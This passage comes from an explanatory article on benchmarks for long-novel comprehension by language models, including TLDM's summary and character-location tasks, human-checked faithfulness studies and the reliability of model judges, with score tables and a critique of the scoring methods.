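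A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one, at least for locations. If a model puts Clara in Lisbon in one answer and in Leeds in the other, at least one answer is wrong, though we cannot tell which from the score. A high score could come from a model that reads well at both lengths or from one that makes the same mistakes twice. Differences between summaries are weaker evidence of error, since two good summaries can differ as much as the two of Trollope's story do.

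The method works best when a model reads chapters much better than whole books. It was fair to assume this of the models of early 2025, but the assumption becomes less safe as models improve. A model that understood every novel perfectly would still lose marks whenever a late flashback caused the joining rule to produce a wrong reference answer.

### Comparing lengths and comparing models

The main TLDM finding, that answers become unstable beyond 64,000 tokens, comes from comparing each model with itself. The method suits this comparison best, but longer books can also have worse references. Suppose a character leaves the story for good in chapter three, and in each later chapter there is a 2% chance (an invented figure) that the model lists them anyway, perhaps because someone tells an old story about them, and records the wrong place. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98⁷,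 or about 13%, in a ten-chapter book and 1 − 0.98⁴⁷, or about 61%, in a fifty-chapter book. Some of the fall in storyworld scores for long novels may come from such errors in the references. Summaries are less exposed to them, because a bad sentence about one chapter does not replace a good sentence about another.

Comparing models with each other is harder, because each has its own reference. Two models could give the same answer about a whole novel and get different scores. If both answer that Tom is in Halifax, a model that placed him there when it read chapter three would score higher than one that had placed him "at sea". A model can also score well by being vague, because if it answers "in England" for most characters, both by chapter and for the whole book, its answers will be very consistent.

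Hamilton and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the models able to process more than 128,000 tokens, and that larger models did better. This means that GPT-4.1's answers about whole novels stayed closest to its own answers about chapters. It may well have been right more often too, but showing that would take other evidence.

One advantage of giving each model its own reference is that style affects the scores less. In the study by Hicke and colleagues, summaries by the smallest Qwen model averaged 225 tokens and those by Llama 4 Scout averaged 1,257. If both had to match a reference written by a third model, their scores would depend partly on how much they wrote like that model. The common reference that Deng and colleagues used carries a similar risk, because GPT-4o wrote the facts, judged the summaries and was one of the eight models tested. Their automatic scoring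 agreed with experts more than 90% of the time, which limits the possible bias but doesn't rule it out.

Their design avoids the joining problem. They give a model the entire novel but ask about one passage, so the reference answer only has to be right about that passage. The drawback is that none of their 814 questions requires the model to work out where everyone is at the end of the book.

A tester who wants to keep TLDM's tasks could score every model against every other model's reference as well as its own. With seven models, this gives 49 comparisons and requires no new answers. The comparisons would show whether a model agrees well only with itself, but they would not reveal errors that all the references share, such as placing Clara in Lisbon.

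### What the researchers say about the limits

In their 2025 preprint, Hamilton and colleagues list "the lack of true ground truth values" as their first limitation. They explain that validated human answers for whole novels would cost too much and take too long to collect, so the benchmark compares each model only with its own performance on short texts. They write that they therefore lack "maximally robust assessments" of how models compare with people.

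According to its abstract, the version published in March 2026 has the same three tasks, seven models and 64,000-token finding. The abstract adds that the cost of manual annotation has kept other novel-based benchmarks small. It doesn't mention a human check of the reference answers or a change to the scoring.

As a partial check, one person could read the ten shortest TLDM texts, each under 24,000 words, in about 16 hours and mark the errors in a model's chapter-built references. This would give a first estimate of d(C, T), though only for books with few chapters. Adding one of the longest novels, which would take at least six and a half hours to read, would give a first indication of whether the references get worse as books get longer.

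## Summarisation: judging whether a plot summary is right

In the first TLDM task, a model summarises a novel in one sentence per chapter. The table compares GPT-4.1's two summaries of *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, Trollope's story about a misplaced mustard plaster.

| Chapter | Chapter-built summary | Whole-book summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unnamed Englishwoman braves confusing corridors and an awkward meeting with hotel staff to fetch mustard | Mrs. Brown obtains mustard from the hotel |
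| 2 | She puts the plaster on a stranger, considers confessing to the night porter and goes back to her room | She puts the plaster on Mr. Jones and flees without waking or helping him |
| 3 | She invents excuses to leave early | She invents excuses to leave early |
| 4 | She explains the mistake after some public embarrassment | The porter finds her handkerchief in Mr. Jones's room, and she has to explain and apologise |
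| 5 | She puts a plaster on Mr. Jones at a hotel, and he turns out to be engaged to her sister | At Thompson Hall the Browns discover that Mr. Jones is her sister's fiancé, and the family forgives her |

The chapter-built version has more of the comedy in the hotel. The whole-book version is better on cause and effect, because it includes the handkerchief that gives Mrs. Brown away. Someone who read only the chapter-built version might think the accident happened twice, since the sentence for chapter 5 begins with it again. But the two versions agree on the main events, so a good scoring rule should rate them as close. It should also give a much lower score to a summary in which Mr. Jones puts the plaster on Mrs. Brown.

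### Scoring by similarity of meaning

Hamilton and colleagues score each pair of summaries by semantic similarity. Programs for this usually turn a text into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. This improves on counting shared words because "obtains mustard" and "fetches a remedy" can count as nearly the same.

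The disadvantage is that two texts can be about the same things and still contradict each other. "Mr. Jones forgives Mrs. Brown" and "Mrs. Brown forgives Mr. Jones" involve the same people and the same act, so their embeddings are likely to be very close. Reversing an outcome causes a similar problem. If the last sentence were changed so that the family refused to forgive Mrs. Brown, the other four sentences would still match, and so would most of the fifth. *LongNovel* tests for swapped roles, statements turned into their opposites and altered outcomes, among other errors.

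Before relying on the scores, a tester can check how serious this problem is by taking a reference summary, swapping two characters or reversing the ending, and scoring the altered copy against the original. If the altered copy scores higher than most accurate summaries, the measure cannot detect that kind of error.

A summary's length can also distort its score. The sentences in the chapter-built example average about forty words, so at one sentence per chapter, a summary of a 27-chapter novel would run to over a thousand words. Some embedding programs process only the first few hundred words of a text, so their score would cover only the opening chapters.

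### TLDM's summary scores

The table gives the scores for whole, unaltered texts. Each score is an average over ten texts, and all seven models date from early 2025. The last column gives each model's random baseline.

| Model | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 | 64,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
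| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | not tested | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | not tested | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 32b | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.62 | not tested | 0.26 |

On texts of up to 64,000 tokens, all seven models score between 0.66 and 0.81, far above their baselines. On longer texts, four of them decline, two drastically. GPT-4.1 stays between 0.80 and 0.82 at every length, and Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash end within 0.01 of their starting scores.

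DeepSeek V3's score of 0.30 on the longest novels is barely better than the score for a summary of the wrong book. Hamilton and colleagues list the model's window as 1 million tokens, but DeepSeek built V3 for 128,000, so the score may be low because the model received only part of each novel, rather than because it read poorly. Gemma's 0.16 is lower than its baseline, which suggests that many of its answers were not usable summaries. Reading a few of each model's answers would show what went wrong.

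Hamilton and colleagues' main claim, which covers all three tasks together, is that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. The summary scores alone do not support this, since three of the four models tested on the longest novels show no real decline. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge this by describing Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reliable at summaries of every length, and they report that the decline is worst on the other two tasks.

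A steady score is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the models kept much of their score in the title-only control. A summary that gets the setting, main characters and broad plot right can probably score well even if several events are wrong.

### Asking people who know the story

The most direct way to find those errors is to ask someone who knows the book. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this for 26 books averaging 121,000 tokens. Paying people to read that much would have been too expensive, so they found 14 people on the freelance site Upwork who had already read recent books for pleasure, and bought copies of the books those readers listed. Nearly all the books came out in 2023 or early 2024, so the models of the time were unlikely to have been trained on them.

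The work went in three stages:

1. Five models summarised every book. Each model summarised the book in chunks and then merged neighbouring summaries until one was left.
2. GPT-4 split each summary into short claims that make sense on their own, about 24 per summary. One was that Patricia Liu confronts June over a manuscript in the novel *Yellowface*.
3. A reader of the book marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave a reason. For the claim about *Yellowface*, the reason was "Patricia never confronts June." The reader also commented on each summary as a whole.

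Each reader received $200 per book and took about 11 hours. Checking the 3,158 claims from 130 summaries cost $5,200, or $40 per summary.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partly supported or impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
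| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 17.2% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 19.9% |

These models are long out of date, so the figures are now useful mainly as an example of what the method can show. The comparison was uneven, because Claude 3 Opus could process most of the books whole while GPT-4 was given about 1,500 words at a time. But chunk size does not fully explain the results, since GPT-4 Turbo was given larger chunks and did no better than GPT-4.

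Kim and colleagues analysed 205 unfaithful claims. About 39% were wrong about the state of a character or relationship and 32% about an event. Refuting half of the claims took indirect reasoning, because no passage in the book contradicted them outright. One such claim was that a character's father pressures him to join the family business, when in the book the father pays bribes to get him the job he wants.

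The readers were fairly reliable. For two books, a second reader judged 115 of the claims and agreed with the first on 91.3% of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.62 because both readers marked most claims as faithful, so they would have agreed on about 77% of them by chance.

Checking claims cannot reveal what a summary leaves out. In their general comments, the readers complained of important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, and in 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found events in the wrong order in 33% to 62% of summaries, depending on the model. Some mistakes came from pages outside the story. For example, models presented people thanked in the acknowledgments as characters, and one inferred a theme about the digital age from the author's social media accounts. Removing such pages before the test prevents these mistakes.

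An author knows a story even better than its readers do. For *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues asked nine writers for 25 stories and had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarise them. The writers had never put the stories online, so the models could not have memorised them. Each writer rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 on coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis. The writers needed only 5 to 10 minutes per story, compared with 60 to 90 for the researchers. The ratings cost $1,250, or $50 per story. Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, which cost another $1,150.

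The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. They marked 104 faithfulness errors, most often about what characters did (39) or felt (23). Some errors came from taking the text too literally. In one story, a narrator on a mountain says, "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator died there, but in the summary the narrator decides to stay at the summit. This error would hardly change a similarity score, and a reader who missed the hint would not object to it.

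GPT-4 and Claude scored slightly higher on the seven stories with flashbacks than on the others, while all three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators. But the longest story was under 10,000 tokens, so these results may not apply to novels. A study of whole novels would also need unpublished books, which few novelists are likely to share for $50.

### Checking whether a summary makes sense by itself

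Judging a summary without the book takes much less work. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023; not the group behind the name cloze test) had four proofreaders look for confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books. Nobody had to read the books, which averaged 190,000 tokens. For each confusing passage, the proofreader wrote down the question it raised. For example, one summary mentions "a mysterious man", and the proofreader asked who he was.

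The proofreaders marked 1,193 passages in about 100 hours, for $3,000. Chang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types:

- missing information about a person, place or object
- missing information about an event
- a missing reason or motive
- a sudden jump in time or perspective
- a detail that does not matter to the plot
- a language mistake
- a contradiction
- a repetition

They then had GPT-4 look for the same eight problems, one sentence at a time. A summary's BooookScore is the share of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds none:

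BooookScore = sentences without a problem / all sentences

People agreed with 78.2% of the problems GPT-4 marked and 79.7% of those the proofreaders marked, so GPT-4 raised false alarms about as often as a person did. Nobody measured how many problems it missed.

The study used the score to compare two ways of summarising a book that is too long for a model's context window. One is the merging method that Kim and colleagues later used. In the other, the model reads the book in order and keeps updating a single summary. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 scored 89.1 out of 100 with merging and 82.5 with updating. Claude 2 scored 91.1 and 78.6, but its updating score rose to 90.9 with chunks of 88,000 tokens, because it then had far fewer updates to make. The proofreaders still preferred the updated summaries 44% of the time, usually because they contained more detail.

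A high BooookScore does not mean that a summary is accurate. Claude 2's summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, gave one character the wrong mother. The sentence reads well, so only someone who knows the book would notice the error. The score may not measure coherence well either. When Subbiah and colleagues computed it for the summaries of their 25 stories, it hardly correlated with the writers' ratings of coherence (0.11). All three models scored between 0.93 and 0.95, although the writers found Llama's summaries clearly less coherent than the others.

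### How reliable are models as judges?

If a model could check claims as well as a person can, testing faithfulness would cost almost nothing. Kim and colleagues tried this on 723 claims from seven of their books. Readers had marked 654 of the claims as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. A judge that called every claim faithful would be right 90% of the time but catch no unfaithful claims, so they reported a separate F1 score for those.

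| Judge | What it saw besides the claim | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The quotations chosen by the human reader | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

Even the best judge was too unreliable to replace the readers. The poor result with the readers' own quotations suggests that a few relevant sentences are often not enough to settle a claim about a novel.

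Subbiah and colleagues found similar problems with short stories. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.46 for coverage and 0.37 for faithfulness, while Claude 2.1's showed almost no correlation. Claude 2.1 gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, but the writers gave full marks to only 27%. A version of the claim-checking method from *FABLES* rated all three models at about 0.99, so it did not detect a difference between them that was obvious to the writers. BERTScore, which compares texts by the embeddings of their words, correlated with the writers' faithfulness ratings at only 0.27.

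Newer models are better judges, but the improvement varies by model. *LongNovel* tested several in 2026 on correct and incorrect summaries of texts of up to 100,000 tokens. Some of the incorrect summaries contained errors that models had made by themselves, and the rest contained errors that the researchers had models insert. The measure was balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. It is the average of the share of incorrect summaries that the judge catches and the share of correct ones that it accepts.

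| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 95% confidence interval at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.76 |

The intervals are wide because there were only 100 summaries at the greatest length. Stronger models have come out since these three, and they may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.67 to 0.75 when it was told to reason step by step before deciding, and most models did better when the summary came after the text instead of before it.

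Detection depended even more on the kind of error. GPT-5.2-chat found 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. False causes were also hard for all the models to detect. The judges also rejected correct summaries because the wording had changed or a minor detail was missing.

False alarms of this kind become a bigger problem as summaries improve. Suppose a summary contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a judge flags 8 of the false ones but also 9 of the 90 true ones. More than half of the 17 flagged claims are then true. A person needs to check each flagged claim before anyone counts it as an error.

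Having a model choose the better of two summaries avoids some of these difficulties but adds others. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 famous books, five times from memory and five times from the full text. The two models then judged every pairing of a memory summary with a full-text one. The full-text summaries won on average, whichever model wrote or judged them. But the memory summaries won most comparisons for *Ulysses* and, for some combinations of writer and judge, nearly all of those for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. GPT-4.1 was more favourable to the memory summaries than Gemini.

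The judges in this experiment saw the two summaries without the book and were told to pick the more complete one, so an invented scene would have counted in a summary's favour. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries for four of the unusual books themselves and generally agreed with the judges. They also found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, so at least some of the summaries written from memory won because the full-text version was unfinished.

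### Which parts of a novel a summary covers

Hicke and colleagues studied coverage by matching summary sentences to chapters. For each chapter, a model received the whole summary with its sentences numbered and returned the numbers of those that describe the chapter. A sentence could match several chapters or none.

Language models match summary sentences to chapters much better than simpler methods do. Even the weakest of the eleven models had an F1 score of 70 against the experts' matches, while matching each sentence to the chapter with the most similar embedding scored 25. Part of the gap arises because the embedding method could choose only one chapter per sentence, whereas sentences in the human summaries describe about two on average. Still, the result is a reason for caution about similarity scores, which can apparently be high for the right novel even when the chapter is wrong.

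The researchers then mapped the human-written Wikipedia summaries of 150 novels and 5,400 summaries by nine models. The models wrote half of their summaries from the novel itself and half from only its title and author. The table shows results for the human summaries, two of the most capable models and the weakest one, with each model's results averaged over both conditions.

| | Human | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 2.5 (7b) |
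|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters that no sentence describes | 22% | 17% | 24% | 43% |
| Sentences per chapter | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Average position in the book (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Linearity | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

GPT 5.4 covered more chapters than the human authors did, and in more detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the human authors. The models skipped fewer chapters when they had the text of the novel (27%) than when they did not (42%).

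The models also gave more space to endings than people did, especially when they had the novel's text. The average position was 0.57 with the text and 0.53 without it, compared with 0.54 for the human summaries. These differences look small, but for GPT 5.4 and several other models, much of the extra space went to the last few chapters. The tendency was stronger in larger models.

Earlier studies also found that models overemphasised endings. Chang and colleagues found that Claude 2, when it read *A History of Burning* in large chunks, left out the whole story of the first generation and concentrated on the end. Readers in the study by Kim and colleagues complained of too much emphasis on the ending in at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries. This therefore seems to be a lasting tendency of models that read long texts in one go. It is an error when the summary leaves out the beginning.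 Otherwise it isn't necessarily one, because endings matter and Wikipedia's editors are not the final authority on what belongs in a summary.

Hicke and colleagues looked for a cause inside one small model, Qwen 3.5 (9b), by measuring its attention weights as it summarised four novels. These weights control how much each part of the input influences the next word. In 63% of cases, the chapter with the most attention was one that the summary sentence described. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the figure was 86% or 95%, depending on the instructions. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, it was 25% or 33%. The model's attention seems to have been less accurate in longer books, though four novels and one model are too few to be sure.

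Linearity, the last row of the table, measures how closely a summary follows the order of the chapters. The researchers list the sentences that describe chapter 1, then those that describe chapter 2, and so on, and check how far the sentence numbers are from running in ascending order. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if they run in perfect order. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in order − pairs out of order) / all pairs

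A summary can have a low linearity and still put events in the right order. In the invented novel about Clara, the Lisbon scene comes second in the book but first in time. A summary that begins in Lisbon, moves to Leeds and ends in Halifax follows the order of events in the story. Its first sentence describes chapter 2 and its second describes chapter 1, so the list reads 2, 1, 3. Two pairs are in order and one is not, which gives a linearity of 0.33. To check the order of events in a summary, a tester has to know when they happen in the story.

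### Checking faithfulness, coverage and order separately

These studies suggest a procedure that a small team could follow with recent novels:

1. **List the events.** Before seeing any summaries, someone who has read the book lists its main events and puts them in the order in which they happen in the story. A second reader goes over the list. For each event, they note the chapter that describes it.
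2. **Check faithfulness.** A model splits each summary into claims, leaving out words such as "later" that only concern order. A reader of the book marks each claim as true or false. The score is the share of true claims.
3. **Check coverage.** The reader ticks off the listed events that appear in the summary. An event counts even if the summary has some detail of it wrong, because step 2 has already penalised the mistake. The score is the share of events ticked.
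4. **Check order.** The reader writes down the order in which the events happen according to the summary, taking account of phrases such as "twenty years earlier". The score is the share of pairs of events in the right order.

Checking the claims in seven models' summaries of 20 books would cost $5,600 at the rate in *FABLES*, about $40 per summary. A model can reduce the cost by doing a first pass, provided that the tester measures how well it detects errors. The tester can do this by planting errors in correct summaries, including swapped roles and reversed outcomes, and counting how many the model finds. Readers should then check everything the model flags and a random sample of what it accepts. It is best to have people check the order of events for now, because GPT-5.2-chat rarely detected mistakes in it.

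Three short summaries of the invented novel show why the scores should stay separate. The list has three events: a sailor gives Clara the letter in Lisbon, Clara burns it in Leeds while Tom begs her not to, and Tom goes to sea from Halifax.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara burns a letter in Leeds while Tom begs her not to. | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | no pairs |
| A sailor gives Clara a letter in Lisbon. Years later, Tom burns it in Leeds while Clara begs him not to. Tom then goes to sea from Halifax. | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
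| Clara burns a letter in Leeds while Tom begs her not to. Later, a sailor gives her the letter in Lisbon. Tom then goes to sea from Halifax. | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The second and third summaries would both average 0.89, although one has the wrong person burning the letter and the other has Clara burning it before she receives it.

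## Storyworld reporting: where each character is

In the second TLDM task, a model lists every individual character in a novel and gives the last physical location of each. For *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, a good answer would put the Browns, Mr. Jones and his fiancée at Thompson Hall, and the night porter at the hotel in Paris.

The model first has to recognise different names for the same person. GPT-4.1's chapter-by-chapter summaries call Mrs. Brown "an Englishwoman" in chapter 1 and do not name Mr. Jones until chapter 5. If its location lists used the same labels, the joined list would include both characters twice, with the unnamed Mr. Jones still in Paris. The model also has to notice when characters move, even if the book only implies it, and to drop locations that are out of date. For example, the last chapter mentions the accident in Paris again, but Mr. Jones is in England by then.

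### Being in a place and being mentioned with it

The task grew out of computational literary studies, where researchers track characters' movements to find out, for example, who in fiction is free to travel. Soni, Sihra and colleagues (2023) worked on a small version of the problem in *Grounding Characters and Places in Narrative Texts*. (Matthew Wilkens worked on both this study and TLDM.) The researchers collected 2,506 passages, mostly from old novels, in which a character and a place appear within ten tokens of each other, and asked how the character and the place are related.

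Their examples from *Around the World in Eighty Days* show why this is difficult. Phileas Fogg goes to his bedroom and leaves Yokohama, but he also sleeps as peacefully as if he were at home in London and wishes to go to Liverpool on a ship whose captain refuses to take him. A program that records every place mentioned near Fogg's name would put him in Liverpool.

The annotators set aside 522 passages, in which the software had mislabelled something or the text did not refer to a particular person or place. They sorted the other 1,984 into six categories.

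| Relation of character to place | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In it | 868 | 44% |
| No relation | 622 | 31% |
| Near it | 184 | 9% |
| Going to it and certain to arrive | 171 | 9% |
| Coming from it | 98 | 5% |
| Passing through it | 41 | 2% |

They also recorded whether the character is in the place at that moment or only lives or works there, and whether the scene is happening now or is a memory. In a story by Tagore, a boy sits in a parlour and remembers the river-banks where he used to play, so a list of last known locations should put him in the parlour.

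People often disagree about such passages. Two annotators independently labelled 261 of them using the six categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. GPT-4 chose the right category 51.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a small model trained on the annotations and 43.5% for always answering "in". Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but these passages are still ambiguous.

Researchers can still learn from imperfect labels if they have enough books, because some errors cancel out in the averages. Soni and colleagues applied their trained model to a larger collection and found that protagonists move around more than other characters, and that women spend more of their time indoors than men. *Small Worlds. Measuring the Mobility of Characters in English-Language Fiction* covers more than 13,000 books published since 1789 and finds that characters in fiction travel much shorter distances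 than people in nonfiction. A benchmark that scores one list for one novel doesn't average over many books, so every error affects the score.

### Comparing two lists

TLDM scores the whole-book list against the chapter-built one partly by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number of different items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here are two invented answers to the question of where everyone is at the end of chapter 3 of *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, when the Browns are still at the hotel.

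| Character | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Brown | Paris | the hotel |
| Mr. Brown | Paris | the hotel |
| The night porter | the hotel | the hotel |
| The stranger | his bedroom | not listed |
| Jane (Mrs. Brown's sister) | not listed | Thompson Hall |

Each list has four characters. The lists share three of the five different characters, so the Jaccard similarity of the names is 3/5, or 0.60. If each item is a character paired with a location, the lists share only one of seven different pairs, the night porter at the hotel, so the similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14.

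The difference between 0.14 and 0.60 is entirely due to wording. Neither list puts anyone in the wrong place. The hotel is in Paris, so both locations given for the Browns are correct, and a rule that accepted either wording would count three matching pairs and give 3/5 again.

Hamilton and colleagues describe their storyworld score as Jaccard similarity plus semantic similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The semantic part should help with different wordings, but the paper doesn't explain how the two parts combine or whether the Jaccard part uses names or pairs. This matters a lot. Suppose that an embedding program gives "Paris" and "the hotel" a similarity of 0.3 (an invented figure). The average similarity of location for the three shared characters is then (0.3 + 0.3 + 1) / 3, or 0.53, and the two lists could receive any of these scores:

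| Possible rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the name overlap and the location similarity | (0.60 + 0.53) / 2 | 0.57 |
| Multiply them | 0.60 × 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Count pairs, treating locations as equal if their similarity is above 0.8 | 1 / 7 | 0.14 |

Comparing new results with the published ones requires the exact rule, which is in the public code. The random baseline is almost exactly zero for storyworlds, whereas mismatched summaries score about 0.26. Since lists from two different novels seldom share any names, this probably means that locations count only for characters who appear in both lists.

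### TLDM's storyworld scores

These are the scores for whole, unaltered texts, averaged over ten texts in each length group.

| Model | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 | 64,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
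| DeepSeek V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.11 | not tested | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 | not tested | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 32b | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | not tested | 0.00 |

The scores range from 0.10 to 0.25 on the shortest texts and from 0.00 to 0.09 on the longest. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.80 on summaries of the same short texts.

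To get a sense of what such low numbers could mean, suppose the score were a plain Jaccard similarity over pairs. If two lists of n characters agree on k pairs, then J = k / (2n − k), so the share of characters on which they agree is

k / n = 2J / (1 + J)

A score of 0.25 would then mean agreement on 40% of the characters, and 0.09 would mean agreement on about 17%. Two lists that agreed on half of the characters would score only 0.33.

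Larger models did not do better on the shortest texts. Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the three smallest, all scored higher than GPT-4.1. This is probably because their location phrases varied less from one answer to the next, rather than because they followed short novels better.

### Lost tracking or a strict score?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that models become less consistent about the storyworld as they go from chapters to whole books. The scoring rule could also be lowering scores by penalising correct answers that are worded differently. Both could be true, and each may contribute differently to the low scores on short texts and to the decline on long ones.

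*Locations of Characters in Narratives* (Özyurt, Arkhmammadova and Yuret, 2025) provides good evidence about how a character's location can be worded. Its dataset marks 249 character locations across fifteen of Hans Christian Andersen's stories and 264 across the whole of Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. For each location, human annotators wrote down every acceptable wording the text had offered so far. In "The Real Princess", for example, the accepted answers for the prince include "his palace", "the castle" and "at home", and those for the queen are "the bedroom" and "the palace".

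They then gave five older models a passage that ended where the character's location became clear, and asked where the character was. They scored the answers by exact matching and by fuzzy matching. In exact matching, the answer had to be identical to one of the accepted wordings after common words and the character's name were removed. In fuzzy matching, the shorter of the two phrases only had to closely match part of the longer one.

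| Model | Andersen, exact | Andersen, fuzzy | *Persuasion*, exact | *Persuasion*, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 48.6% | 56.2% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| T0++ | 48.2% | 57.0% | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 24.5% | 61.9% | 9.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-J | 23.7% | 41.8% | 19.3% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 48.6% | 14.8% | 26.9% |

On Andersen's stories, LLaMA 2 came a distant third with exact matching and first with fuzzy matching. Fuzzy matching can be too lenient, since a rambling answer that mentions several places can pass if one of them is right. But exact matching can more than halve a model's score and change the ranking, even when it accepts several wordings for each location.

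People don't agree perfectly on locations either. A second group of annotators marked Andersen's stories from scratch. The two sets of annotations shared 165 entries, and another 148 appeared in only one set, for a Jaccard similarity of 165/313, or 0.53. Some mismatches may have arisen because the annotators chose different moments to mark. But the annotators were careful readers and the stories were under 5,000 tokens, so a score near 1 is not a realistic target for lists of characters from a novel.

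The low scores on short texts are therefore probably due mostly to the scoring. Wording alone does not easily explain the decline on longer texts, since it should lower scores about as much in a long book as in a short one. But the chapter-built list also gets longer, because it includes everyone who appears in any chapter, even cab drivers and housemaids, while the whole-book prompt asks the model to be brief. Suppose a model lists 8 of the 10 characters in a short story and 20 of the 60 in a long novel, and gets every location right. Its Jaccard similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.33 because it left out minor characters. The paper does not say whether the whole-book prompt includes the list of names from the chapters, which would reduce this problem.

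For DeepSeek V3 and Gemma, the drop may have little to do with either explanation. Their summary scores collapsed at the same lengths, so something went wrong with their answers in general. GPT-4.1 gives better evidence of lost tracking. Its summary scores stayed at about 0.8 at every length, while its storyworld score fell from 0.27 in the second length group to 0.09 in the last. The average storyworld score also fell when the prompt asked about a larger part of the book. Both results are consistent with models losing track, but longer lists of characters would also produce them.

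A tester can separate the possibilities by reporting three numbers instead of one. The first is the share of names that appear in both lists. The second is the share of those characters whose locations are compatible, counting a hotel in Paris as compatible with Paris. The third is the score from comparing two runs of the chapter prompts, which shows how high a model scores when the length of the text is not a factor. A person should also read some of the mismatches. If most are pairs like "Paris" and "the hotel", the score is weak evidence of how well the model tracks characters.

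### Novels with a checked answer at every step

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses them in OAKS-N, a set of 870 questions about 39 novels. (This is not the group behind *FABLES*.) The answers change as the story goes on, an average of 4.7 times per question. The questions cover many kinds of changing facts, not only locations.

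The novels average about 150,000 tokens. The model receives the text in chunks of 2,000 tokens, and after each chunk it answers the same questions using everything it has received so far. Its score on a question is the share of times it chose the answer that was correct at that point in the text, and the overall score is the average over all questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions for OAKS-N. Freelancers who knew the books then checked the answers and the supporting evidence at every step, and rewrote or removed poor questions, leaving 55% of the original number. The checking cost $17,400, or $20 per question. Annotation cost nothing for TLDM, but OAKS-N can be used to check whether a model's answers are right.

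Questions have 5.5 options on average, so guessing would score around 18%. The table shows four of the models. The last three columns divide the questions by how often the answer changes.

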